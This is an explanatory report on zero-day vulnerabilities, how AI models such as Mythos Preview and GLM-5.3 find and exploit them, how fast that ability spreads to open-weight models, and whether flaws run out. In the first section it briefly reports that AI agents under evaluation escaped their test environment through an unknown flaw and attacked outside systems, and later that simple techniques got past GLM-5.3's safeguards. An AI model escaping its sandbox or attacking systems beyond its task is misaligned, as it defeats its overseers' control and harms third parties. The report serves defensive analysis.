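# Zero-day vulnerabilities and catastrophic risk as AI spreads

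## What a zero-day is, and the argument that AI could expose many systems at once

A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system for which the party responsible has no fix, usually because it does not yet know the flaw exists. The name refers to the number of days defenders have had to prepare. According to TechTarget's dictionary entry *zero-day vulnerability*, the term first described new programs that hackers took from a developer's systems before release, and only later came to cover the flaws that let the hackers in.

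Automated tools have long found large numbers of possible flaws, but human experts still had to check, prove and repair them. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys the evidence on AI in vulnerability research, describes how quickly this has changed. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, almost always without human help. The company let only selected partners use the model. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

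Unrelated organisations run the same operating systems, libraries and devices, so one flaw can be present in all of them. If AI finds such flaws faster than people can repair them, and attackers have the same AI, a great many systems could be vulnerable in the same few weeks. Whether that would be a catastrophe or only a more damaging version of a familiar problem depends on several claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

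### Vulnerability, exploit and attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone make it do what its owners meant to prevent. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of such flaws, define it more technically as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A billing system fails on confidentiality if it shows one customer another customer's invoices, on integrity if it lets that customer change them, and on availability if one malformed message crashes it. The program tells its members to count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not the theft of a machine.

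An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, often a short program or a specially built file. An exploit can exist without anyone having used it in an attack. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme through which Anthropic gives defenders access to Mythos Preview, counts published exploit code to gauge what attackers have available, and recorded attacks to gauge what they put to use. One is a poor guide to the other, because attackers ignore many flaws for which anyone can download an exploit, and they often rely on code that nobody has published.

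The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *zero day attack*, defines the term as an attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware or software vulnerability. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 42 incidents they had collected, along with two public repositories of 380 and 892 records. They concluded that the novelty lay in the undisclosed flaw and not in the attackers' behaviour.

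Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports a recent case that fits that description. Intruders used three unknown flaws to get into Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance for remote access to company networks. Once in, they stole credentials and looked for stored passwords and recovery keys, as intruders usually do. The security firm Volexity noticed the operation, disrupted it and told Ivanti, though the appliance's own integrity checker had missed the activity. An unknown flaw gives an attacker a way in that nobody can yet close, but defenders can still detect what the attacker does next.

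An n-day is a vulnerability that is public or that the vendor has already fixed, but that remains open on any system without the fix. The "n" is the number of days since the disclosure or fix.

### One flaw, from first mistake to last repair

Suppose a small open-source library called Tallow unpacks compressed files. A web host runs it directly. A software company has copied it into a document-management product, which a hospital uses. A cold-storage warehouse still runs it in a refrigeration controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business. This example is invented, but each step has real counterparts.

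| Date | Event | Standing of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2019 | Tallow's maintainer introduces the flaw by forgetting to check a length field | Zero-day for everyone; nobody knows |
| 12 January 2026 | A researcher finds it | Zero-day; only the researcher knows |
| 15 January | The researcher reports it, and a 90-day embargo begins | Zero-day; the maintainer knows but has no fix |
| 27 February | Criminals who found the flaw independently attack a payroll firm | Zero-day, now in use |
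| 24 March | The maintainer fixes it in a new release | N-day for the web host; still a zero-day for the hospital and the warehouse |
| 26 March | The maintainer publishes the details, 20 days before the deadline | As before, but any attacker can now study it |
| 30 March | The web host installs the fix | Closed at the web host |
| 2 April | A second group builds an exploit from the published fix and attacks widely | N-day attack on direct users, zero-day attack on the hospital |
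| 12 May | The software company ships an update for its product | N-day for the hospital |
| 20 June | The hospital installs the update | Closed at the hospital |
| No date | The controller's maker no longer exists | Open at the warehouse until it replaces the controller |

"Zero-day" describes a flaw in relation to whoever is responsible for a given system. On 2 April, the web host has closed the flaw, but it is an n-day for other direct users of Tallow who have been slow to update. It is a zero-day for the hospital, whose supplier has no fix to offer.

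People also disagree about which event ends the zero-day period. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, sorts the competing usages by the order of events. The US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it has found uses "zero-day" for a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. By that definition, Tallow's flaw stops being a zero-day on 15 January. Others reserve the term for a flaw that becomes public before the vendor knows of it, which never happens here, or before a fix exists, which happens here only for users of the document product and the controller. The February attack is a zero-day attack if the test is whether a fix existed, but not if the test is whether the maintainer knew. For a defender, the existence of a fix is the test with practical consequences, and by that test the library's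 own flaw remains a zero-day until 24 March.

The warehouse has what CERT/CC calls a forever day, a flaw that will probably never be fixed. A real one came to light in November 2026 in Idunno.AntiCsrf, an abandoned library that older websites still use to protect against forged requests. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reported that attackers began probing for the flaw within about a week of researchers disclosing it, and that a patch is unlikely because nobody has updated the project for many years. The flaw is public, like an n-day, but has no fix, like a zero-day, so the only remedy is to replace the library.

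*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reports that the fix came before disclosure in about 86% of 312 cases and after it in about 6%. The public record is much thinner for flaws that attackers have used. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected open data on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the disclosure of 98% of them but a patch for only 15.7%, and they could not find the date on which someone told the vendor for any of them. Outsiders can therefore almost never fill in a table like Tallow's for a real flaw that attackers have used, and claims about how long such flaws stay open rest on partial evidence.

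### Records, ratings and disclosure

A CVE record is an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities, with an identifier, a description and at least one public reference. Organisations such as software suppliers, open-source projects, national response teams and research groups may issue records. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted 418,263 records in early November 2026. Since a record accompanies public disclosure, the catalogue can't show how many flaws remain unfound.

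Severity ratings mostly follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) notes that the volume of disclosures makes it hard to set priorities by score, and that many zero-days first become public without a CVE identifier, which complicates early assessment. A score also reflects how severe a flaw is, not whether anyone is using it. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reported on four flaws under active attack, one of which had only a medium rating. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a separate daily forecast, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw within the next 30 days.

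The known-exploited list is a catalogue of flaws with reliable evidence of attack, kept by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a listing: a CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation, and a clear action for defenders to take. Exploitation includes failed attempts, even against a decoy machine, but not scanning or demonstration code. The list held 1,766 entries in the data that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used, well under 1% of the number of CVE records. They warn against treating a listing date as the date of the first attack, because CISA listed 287 flaws on the catalogue's first day that attackers had already begun using, in many cases probably years before.

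A listing can affect how quickly US federal civilian agencies must repair a flaw. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a new directive on security updates, and HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* gives its four criteria: how exposed the machine is, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much damage it allows. CyberScoop reported that an agency has three days to repair a flaw that meets all four.

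Coordinated disclosure means privately reporting a flaw to whoever can fix it, then publishing the details after an agreed period of secrecy, or embargo, commonly 90 days. The practice exists because many people fear immediate full disclosure, which, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), could lead to wide exploitation before anyone can put a defence in place. It is a custom, and the CVE Program does not require its members to adopt any particular disclosure policy. An embargo protects people only if rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, is rare. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. That figure may no longer hold if many people point similar AI models at the same code. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in the web language PHP within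 six weeks.

### Common-cause failure and cascade

A single flaw can harm many organisations through two kinds of failure, which are often confused in discussions of AI and cyber risk. In a common-cause failure, many systems fail at once because they share the same flawed part. If the April attackers send one malicious file to the web host's competitors, the hospital and the warehouse, all of them can fail on the same afternoon even if nothing but Tallow connects them.

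A cascade is the spread of failure from one system to others that depend on it. When the payroll firm goes down, forty employers can't pay their staff, even though none of them has ever run Tallow and their own software still works.

Cascades and common-cause failures also need different defences. Isolation and fallback arrangements limit cascades. A second, independent payroll provider, for example, would protect the employers. Fast repair, or real variety in the software, limits common-cause failures. A backup server doesn't help if it runs the same library as the main one, because the same file will break both.

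*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models an enterprise as a network of interdependent systems with a limited capacity for repairs. In its simulations, once useful discoveries arrive faster than staff can deal with them, the backlog grows rapidly and the risk to the whole network rises more than proportionally. How far this simulated result applies to real enterprises depends on whether their repair capacity stays fixed while discovery speeds up.

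### The argument in five premises

The case for treating all this as a catastrophic risk is seldom set out in full. It needs at least these steps:

1. **Deployed systems hold many unknown flaws.** Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026 people reported severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more in widely used code several times as often as before. Somebody had missed them all that time.
2. **AI makes finding flaws cheap, and the ability spreads fast.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names the discovery of software vulnerabilities as an area with particularly strong evidence that AI gives real help. By the count of Lbath and colleagues, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed the first systems to find flaws unaided within 10 to 14 months, depending on how accurate the reports had to be.
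3. **Shared components turn one flaw into the exposure of many systems.** Anil Dash (2026) compares the situation to the Y2K bug, when organisations everywhere had to update at once, except that this time nobody knows which systems have the problem or when the deadline falls.
4. **Attackers act before defenders install repairs.** In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* the explanation for the delay is that large organisations test updates first, because an update can break the system underneath. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.
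5. **The combined harm can exceed what societies absorb.** This is a claim about hospitals, payments, food and power, and no count of vulnerabilities can establish it.

The conclusion is that the spread of AI that finds flaws is a catastrophic risk.

Even if software has many flaws and AI makes them easy to find, AI may not expose many systems at once, because defenders can use the same tools. If software companies search their own code first and customers install the fixes promptly, a surge of discoveries makes everyone safer. The argument holds only if attackers exploit serious flaws often enough before those fixes are installed.

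Shared components can also give a misleading picture of exposure, because a flaw may affect only some configurations. Help Net Security noted that one of the Cisco flaws CISA listed in October 2026 affects an email gateway only if a particular reputation service is switched on and a scanning component is out of date. One company may therefore be exposed while another with the same gateway is not. The number of organisations that run a product is an upper limit on how many an attacker can reach through it.

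The first four premises could all hold and the last still fail, and something close to this has already happened. *Cyber Superstorms*, an essay on AI and cyber crises, lists fifteen events between 2014 and 2025 in which a vulnerability forced organisations across whole industries into weeks of emergency work. They include WannaCry, which encrypted over 200,000 computers in 150 countries within days. Societies absorbed all fifteen, at great expense. The essay proposes asking how often such crises will come instead of counting zero-days, since a second may arrive while responders are still worn out from the first. That seems the right question, but it shifts the argument from one enormous event to an accumulation of large ones, and evidence of such an accumulation does not show that a single enormous event will happen.

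The list also leaves out motive. An attacker has to want mass damage, or at least not mind causing it. The intruders in the Ivanti case worked covertly, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to use a zero-day sparingly, because wide use leads to discovery and then a fix. *Cyber Superstorms* cites the security researcher Joshua Saxe's related point that attackers take the easiest route to what they want, and that turning a new flaw into a working operation takes much more skill and infrastructure than finding it. Criminals who can get in with a stolen password may have little use for zero-days, even if they become easy to get.

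Some of the danger would remain even if one of the argument's premises were false. If there were no unknown flaws left to find, attackers could still use n-days, which are flaws already publicly known, against systems without the latest fixes. WannaCry happened without AI, so making flaws easier to find would change how often such events occur and how many groups can cause them.

The argument fits software best. Every premise applies there in its plain sense, and public records exist against which to test most of them.

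The argument fits biological safeguards less well. Synthesis screening is the set of checks that DNA suppliers run on orders and customers to catch dangerous sequences. If many suppliers share a screening method, a blind spot in it would be a common-cause failure. But anyone who got through would have only a piece of DNA and would still have to make something harmful from it, a long step that the software version of the argument does not include. One order to one supplier might also be enough to cause harm, without thousands of open systems, so the premise about shared components matters less here and the premise about harm matters more. There is also far less of a public record to check, because the CVE catalogue covers technical cybersecurity flaws and has no obvious place for a screening method that misses a sequence.

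The premise that repair is slow is strongest for physical infrastructure. Operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration, often stays in service for a long time, and CERT/CC observes that decisions never to install a fix may be more common there and in safety-critical systems than in ordinary IT. Attackers have already reached this equipment. Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 CISA added three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers to its list of exploited flaws. One of them, with a severity score of 9.9, lets an attacker run commands remotely. The damage such commands could do depends on how many sites use the same controller, whether staff can run the cooling by hand, and how long the stock keeps without it.

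## How well AI finds unknown flaws, and how fast that ability spreads

The argument's second premise is that AI makes unknown flaws cheap to find and that this ability soon spreads beyond the companies that first have it. The evidence for the first claim is now strong, although much of it comes from companies that sell the models. For the second claim, estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up range from about four months to about fourteen. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measure different things.

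### How an AI agent finds and proves a flaw

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setup used at Anthropic. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code for possible flaws, then runs the program to test each one. It continues until it either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with steps to reproduce it.

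A large program has too many files to search with equal care, so the model first rates each file's priority from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes data from the internet or checks logins may get a 5. Separate agents then work through the files from the highest rating down, which also keeps them from all finding the same flaw. Finally, another agent reviews each report and filters out flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.

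Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues looked for were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. They chose these partly because a standard tool detects such errors automatically while the program runs. If the tool detects nothing, the claim fails, however convincing the model's explanation. All 112 bugs they reported in the Firefox browser using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. That record may not carry over to other kinds of flaw. For example, a billing system that shows one customer another's invoice doesn't crash, and recognizing the fault requires knowing what the system was meant to do.

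Somebody has to read every report that comes without proof. Lbath and colleagues found that the share of valid reports ranged from about 5% in 2025 at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, to 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Curl's maintainer complained in 2025 that most reports he received were invalid, but by October 2026 he was describing a high volume of good ones.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a formula for what false reports cost:

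cost per confirmed flaw = (G + V) / (N × s)

Here G is the cost of generating N candidate reports, V is the cost of checking them, and s is the share that turn out to be real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 candidates cost $10,000 to generate and $100 each to check. If 5% are real, each confirmed flaw costs $2,200. If 90% are real, it costs about $122. At the 5% rate, making the model free would only lower the cost to $2,000, because most of the money goes to people checking false reports. Requiring proof removes false candidates before anyone sees them and lets reviewers run a test instead of working through an argument.

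Proof that a flaw exists doesn't show that it is dangerous. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish between candidate reports, vulnerabilities that maintainers have accepted, and flaws with a credible path to attack. They complain that people in public debate count all three together as "bugs". In one of the best-known cases, Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library, that had survived 16 years of human review and automated tests that feed the library millions of random files. But Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

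### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview improved most at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.6 could already find them, but it succeeded only twice when Carlini and colleagues had it try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The researchers had not trained it specifically for this and attribute the jump to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

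In about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found several dozen flaws for under $20,000. The most serious was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total for all the runs is a fairer measure of what a search costs.

Anthropic's partners got the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first members build and maintain software that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic reported in its May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own systems. Anthropic had meanwhile used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws.

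The model rated 6,202 of those candidates high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and high or critical in severity. From this, Anthropic projected that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

The 90.6% figure covers only candidates that the model rated severe, though people often apply it more widely. There is no comparable figure for the other 16,817. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose which candidates reviewers checked first, so the projection assumes that the 1,752 they checked are typical. The model's severity ratings also look less reliable than they did at launch. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger May sample, they kept only about 69% of the real flaws in the top two severity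 categories. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but the later one gives more reason to have a person check severity.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher and writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a fantastic PR move and thought there was "something fishy" about the data, since almost none of the flaws had a patch. His main objection was that Anthropic wouldn't release details and was asking everyone to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws.

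The missing patches gave Anthropic the usual reason to keep the details secret. In April, Carlini and colleagues had tried to make up for this secrecy by publishing hashes of some of their findings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing findings afterwards, but outsiders have nothing to examine until the documents come out, so Schneier was right in June that they couldn't check most of the claims.

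Some evidence comes from outside Anthropic. Pesoli and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs for one Firefox release, 180 of which Mozilla classed as high severity. Mozilla's engineers had to fix them, which makes this count harder to dismiss than Anthropic's own. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's tests confirm that the model has the skill, but not that any particular flaw on Anthropic's list is real. Lbath and colleagues give the Glasswing results their highest grade for evidence, though for the open-source scan they rely on the same 90.6% figure, which came from firms working with Anthropic.

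Schneier's other claim, that Mythos Preview is no better than its rivals, is harder to settle, but rivals were close. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within a month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same simulated attack in two of ten attempts. In June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security firm Aisle claimed to have beaten Mythos in several tests, and researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such a model.

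No one can yet measure which system finds the largest share of existing flaws, because no one knows how many there are. Lbath and colleagues therefore score systems on precision, the share of their reports that are correct. A system that reports only ten easy flaws and misses a hundred hard ones still has perfect precision. The best evidence that Mythos Preview leads is that it kept its precision on code that experts had examined for years, where most of the easy flaws were already gone. By November 2026, no publicly available system had done the same on real software.

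### What the published record shows

Most claims about AI and vulnerabilities are hard to compare, because one company means that its model flagged a suspicious line and another means that its model delivered a finished repair. Lbath and colleagues tried to put all these claims on one scale by asking how much of the work a person still did at each stage: finding a flaw, proving it, repairing it and checking the repair.

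The autonomy levels follow those for self-driving cars. At A0 the system contributes nothing, and at A1 it only gives advice. At A2 it carries out specific steps that a person sets. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but someone has to prepare each target or step in when it gets stuck. At A4 it finishes the job on a given target with no help, and at A5 it also chooses its own targets. A level counts only if most of the results are correct, and "expert" correctness usually means about nine in ten. Each claim also gets an evidence grade of E1 if it rests on the developer's word, E2 if it includes details others can check, or E3 if an outside party has confirmed it.

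AI agents did most of the searching and scoring, drawing on 53,057 sources, and two authors then reviewed the resulting map of 128 dated steps. Eighty-five of the steps rest on direct evidence from real software, 35 on benchmarks and eight on inference.

The method has some weak points. When the two authors first scored a sample of 16 entries, they agreed with the agents on only ten. They then spelled out their scoring preferences, had the agents redo the map, and agreed with them on the highest level in 15 of 16. This shows that the agents could follow the authors' rules, but other reviewers might have chosen different rules. The agents also ran on Anthropic's models, and the evidence includes Anthropic's own claims, which could bias the scores. The authors checked each step against its sources, which gives some protection against this.

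For finding flaws without human help (A4), the map gives these dates:

| Correctness of reports | First system of any kind | First system anyone could sign up for | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most are correct | June 2025 | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| About nine in ten are correct | August 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| About nine in ten, in code that experts had examined for years | May 2026 | None yet | None yet |

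AI agents were finding unknown flaws unattended well before Mythos Preview. The earliest case, from June 2025, is XBOW, a commercial agent whose reports went to companies through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The companies judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine, but XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them, so the agent's accuracy without that review may have been lower. If this case is excluded, the earliest is from August.

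In the April 2026 case, the Chrome team confirmed flaws found by an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. By October, another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had produced reports on a company's working code, and 94.5% of them were correct. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July chose their own targets, which puts them at A5, the far end of the scale. That level has appeared only inside AI laboratories and in tests of their models.

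By these dates, public systems trailed the first system by five to nine months and open-weight models by about ten to fourteen. Lbath and colleagues treat the figures as upper bounds. A model enters the record only when someone publishes checked results from using it on real software, and it may have had the ability for months before that. But the same delay can affect the starting date, so if a laboratory had an unpublished system of this kind in early 2025, the true lag was longer.

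The figures also depend on very few cases. Leaving out a single early source would shrink the nine-month lag for public systems with expert correctness to about a week. The safer conclusion is only that the ability spread within about a year.

CVE records also show signs of this spread. Lbath and colleagues measured what share of credits for finding flaws went to people or groups with no earlier credit. That share fell every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%, then jumped to 70% in 2026. Few records name the tool used, so AI may not explain all of the change, but the jump is what one would expect if people without long training had begun to find real flaws.

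### How far behind open-weight models are

Testing models directly gives shorter lags, because nobody has to wait for a published discovery. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open and closed models on the same exercises to find how old a closed model each open one can match. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to be narrowing.

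AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so every model looked more capable than it would be against a well-run company. This affects the estimated lag between open and closed models less, because both had the same advantage. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Other evaluators get similar results. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also likens GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of a closed model released four months earlier. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that puts the lag at six to seven months. Their own comparison across twelve security benchmarks gives about eight months, with a plausible range of five to ten.

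When AISI published its figures in July, it warned that they could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. In June, the security executive Pukar Hamal had told Axios that China lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model capable enough to justify withholding its weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Developers can therefore reach this level through deliberate training, as Z.ai did, or as a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic says it did. This makes it unlikely that only a few companies will ever reach it.

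Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 against its own Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark that uses flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, or 50 and 56 successes according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic had given partners access to Mythos Preview four months earlier, and CAISI also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier.

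*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never past those of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic ran the tests and has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, so they deserve some caution, and an independent comparison would help. The finding that GLM-5.3 is very capable is better supported, since CAISI reached it separately and AISI had already found the model's predecessor close behind the frontier.

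ExploitBench measures how well a model exploits flaws, but the argument about zero-days starts with finding them. The main comparison of models' ability to find flaws comes from Z.ai. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's claim that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of identifying and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's later restricted model. Nobody had independently verified those scores. Z.ai also said its model was well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working exploits, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. These percentages may not be comparable with Anthropic's 12% and 14%, which count only complete exploits. But they suggest that by the time an open model caught up with Mythos Preview, the best closed models had improved further.

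The four-month and fourteen-month gaps can both be right. Four months is roughly the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one with similar test scores. Fourteen months is the time until someone has publicly shown an open model doing expert work on real software. Defenders should plan around the shorter gap, because attackers don't publish their results.

Open models are often cheaper as well. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. As the OpenBSD search showed, most runs find nothing important and nobody knows beforehand which ones will succeed, so the cost of a run determines how many people can afford to keep trying.

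### What a lag buys

If a few defenders get a capability months before everyone else, they can use those months to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in 2025, and AISI describes it as preparation time. It lasts as long as the diffusion lag, from when defenders first get access to the capability until anyone can run an equivalent model without effective safeguards.

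Another closed model with the same skills shortens defenders' head start but doesn't necessarily end it, because the company running the model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw access. When GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview, Axios concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions a common argument that Mythos can't be so dangerous if GPT-5.5 is about as good and was launched without catastrophe. That is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but it tells us little about open-weight models, for which none of those company controls exist. AISI notes that once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

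Four months is not a long time to fix a vulnerability. Anthropic committed to publishing the details behind its hashes within 135 days (90 plus 45) of reporting each flaw. For a flaw reported on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, that deadline fell on 20 August. Z.ai had planned to release the weights of GLM-5.3 about a week later. Many flaws that Anthropic reported from late April onwards could therefore still have been secret, and some unpatched, when a comparable model became free to download. Fixes often come well before the deadline, but most of the flaws that Anthropic sent to outside maintainers still had no fix in November.

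The buffer helps most where the people with early access also control the code. Mozilla could search Firefox, fix what it found and send the fixes to users in an ordinary update. A volunteer who maintains a small library has to wait for someone else to run the search, then deal with the reports in whatever time is left. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

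Each stronger model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, so each starts a new buffer period in which defenders who have the model try to find and fix flaws before other developers catch up. Mythos 5 had already opened a new lead in exploitation when GLM-5.3 appeared. If the lag stays at four to seven months while new models keep arriving, the owners of important software will have to repeat the search with each one, even if they haven't finished repairing the flaws the last one found.

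A commentary in Lawfare urges governments to prepare for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their own computer. Whether governments should also try to delay this by restricting models is a separate question. Either way, judging by the record so far, defenders have months to prepare and would be unwise to count on years.

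## Whether the supply of unknown flaws can run out

A head start of a few months helps defenders most if a program has few enough flaws for them to find and fix nearly all of them. If Mozilla's search of Firefox removes most of the flaws an attacker could find, an attacker using an open-weight model that catches up four months later will find few others, but removing only one flaw in a thousand would barely hinder the attacker. Bruce Schneier asked in a 2014 essay for The Atlantic whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Some practitioners now expect the surge of discoveries to end once people have searched the existing code, but Lbath and colleagues point out that this forecast assumes flaws are sparse.

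Nobody can count unknown flaws, so researchers look for signs that they are becoming scarcer. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, say that fixes should become less frequent as flaws run out. Researchers looked for this pattern long before AI could find flaws, and they disagreed about whether it was there.

### Looking for a decline in old software

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla found no convincing evidence that people find fewer flaws in software as it ages. He used a US government database to work out when 1,391 flaws had entered the software. He also followed four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, as they aged. If the supply of flaws in a release were running out, people should have found fewer each quarter, but none of the four showed a statistically significant trend. When he grouped flaws by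 the year they were introduced, the rate of discovery clearly declined only for those from 1999.

He then pooled all the flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline. Even so, it took about three years to find half of the remaining flaws (he gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). His data were consistent with either a slow decline or no decline.

Rescorla concluded that finding flaws might do more harm than good. Announcing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many machines will not have the fix yet. If the finder keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it too. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected harm only if

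p × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Here p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. Private harm is the damage attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and public harm is the damage they do after it is announced. If public harm is 100 and private harm is 25, both invented figures, disclosure reduces expected harm only if p is above 80%. If flaws are plentiful, p is close to zero, so the finder should say nothing.

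That result depends heavily on how fast people install fixes. If automatic updates cut the public harm from 100 to 5, disclosure is worthwhile once p is above about 17%. Rescorla noted that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. His argument is therefore weaker for a modern browser than for the servers of 2004, though it may still hold for equipment that nobody updates.

Ozment and Schechter answered him two years later in *Milk or Wine*, with better data on a single system. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first and recorded every change to the code. If even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They traced 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and found that 87 were already in the code when the study period began in 1998.

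Reports of those 87 older flaws did become less frequent. Their table shows that developers fixed 51 in the first three years and 21 in the last three. The decline was slow, and the flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. It also began later than Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated from a smaller data set.

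In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs had become more secure and had fewer flaws left.

Researchers can count reported flaws but not the hours people spend looking for them, which is the most obvious weakness in all this work. A steady rate of discovery could mean that there are plenty of flaws or that more people are searching for fewer of them, and a falling rate could mean that people have lost interest in searching. Neuhaus and Plattner found that the number of people committing fixes to Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a count of fixes may partly measure staffing.

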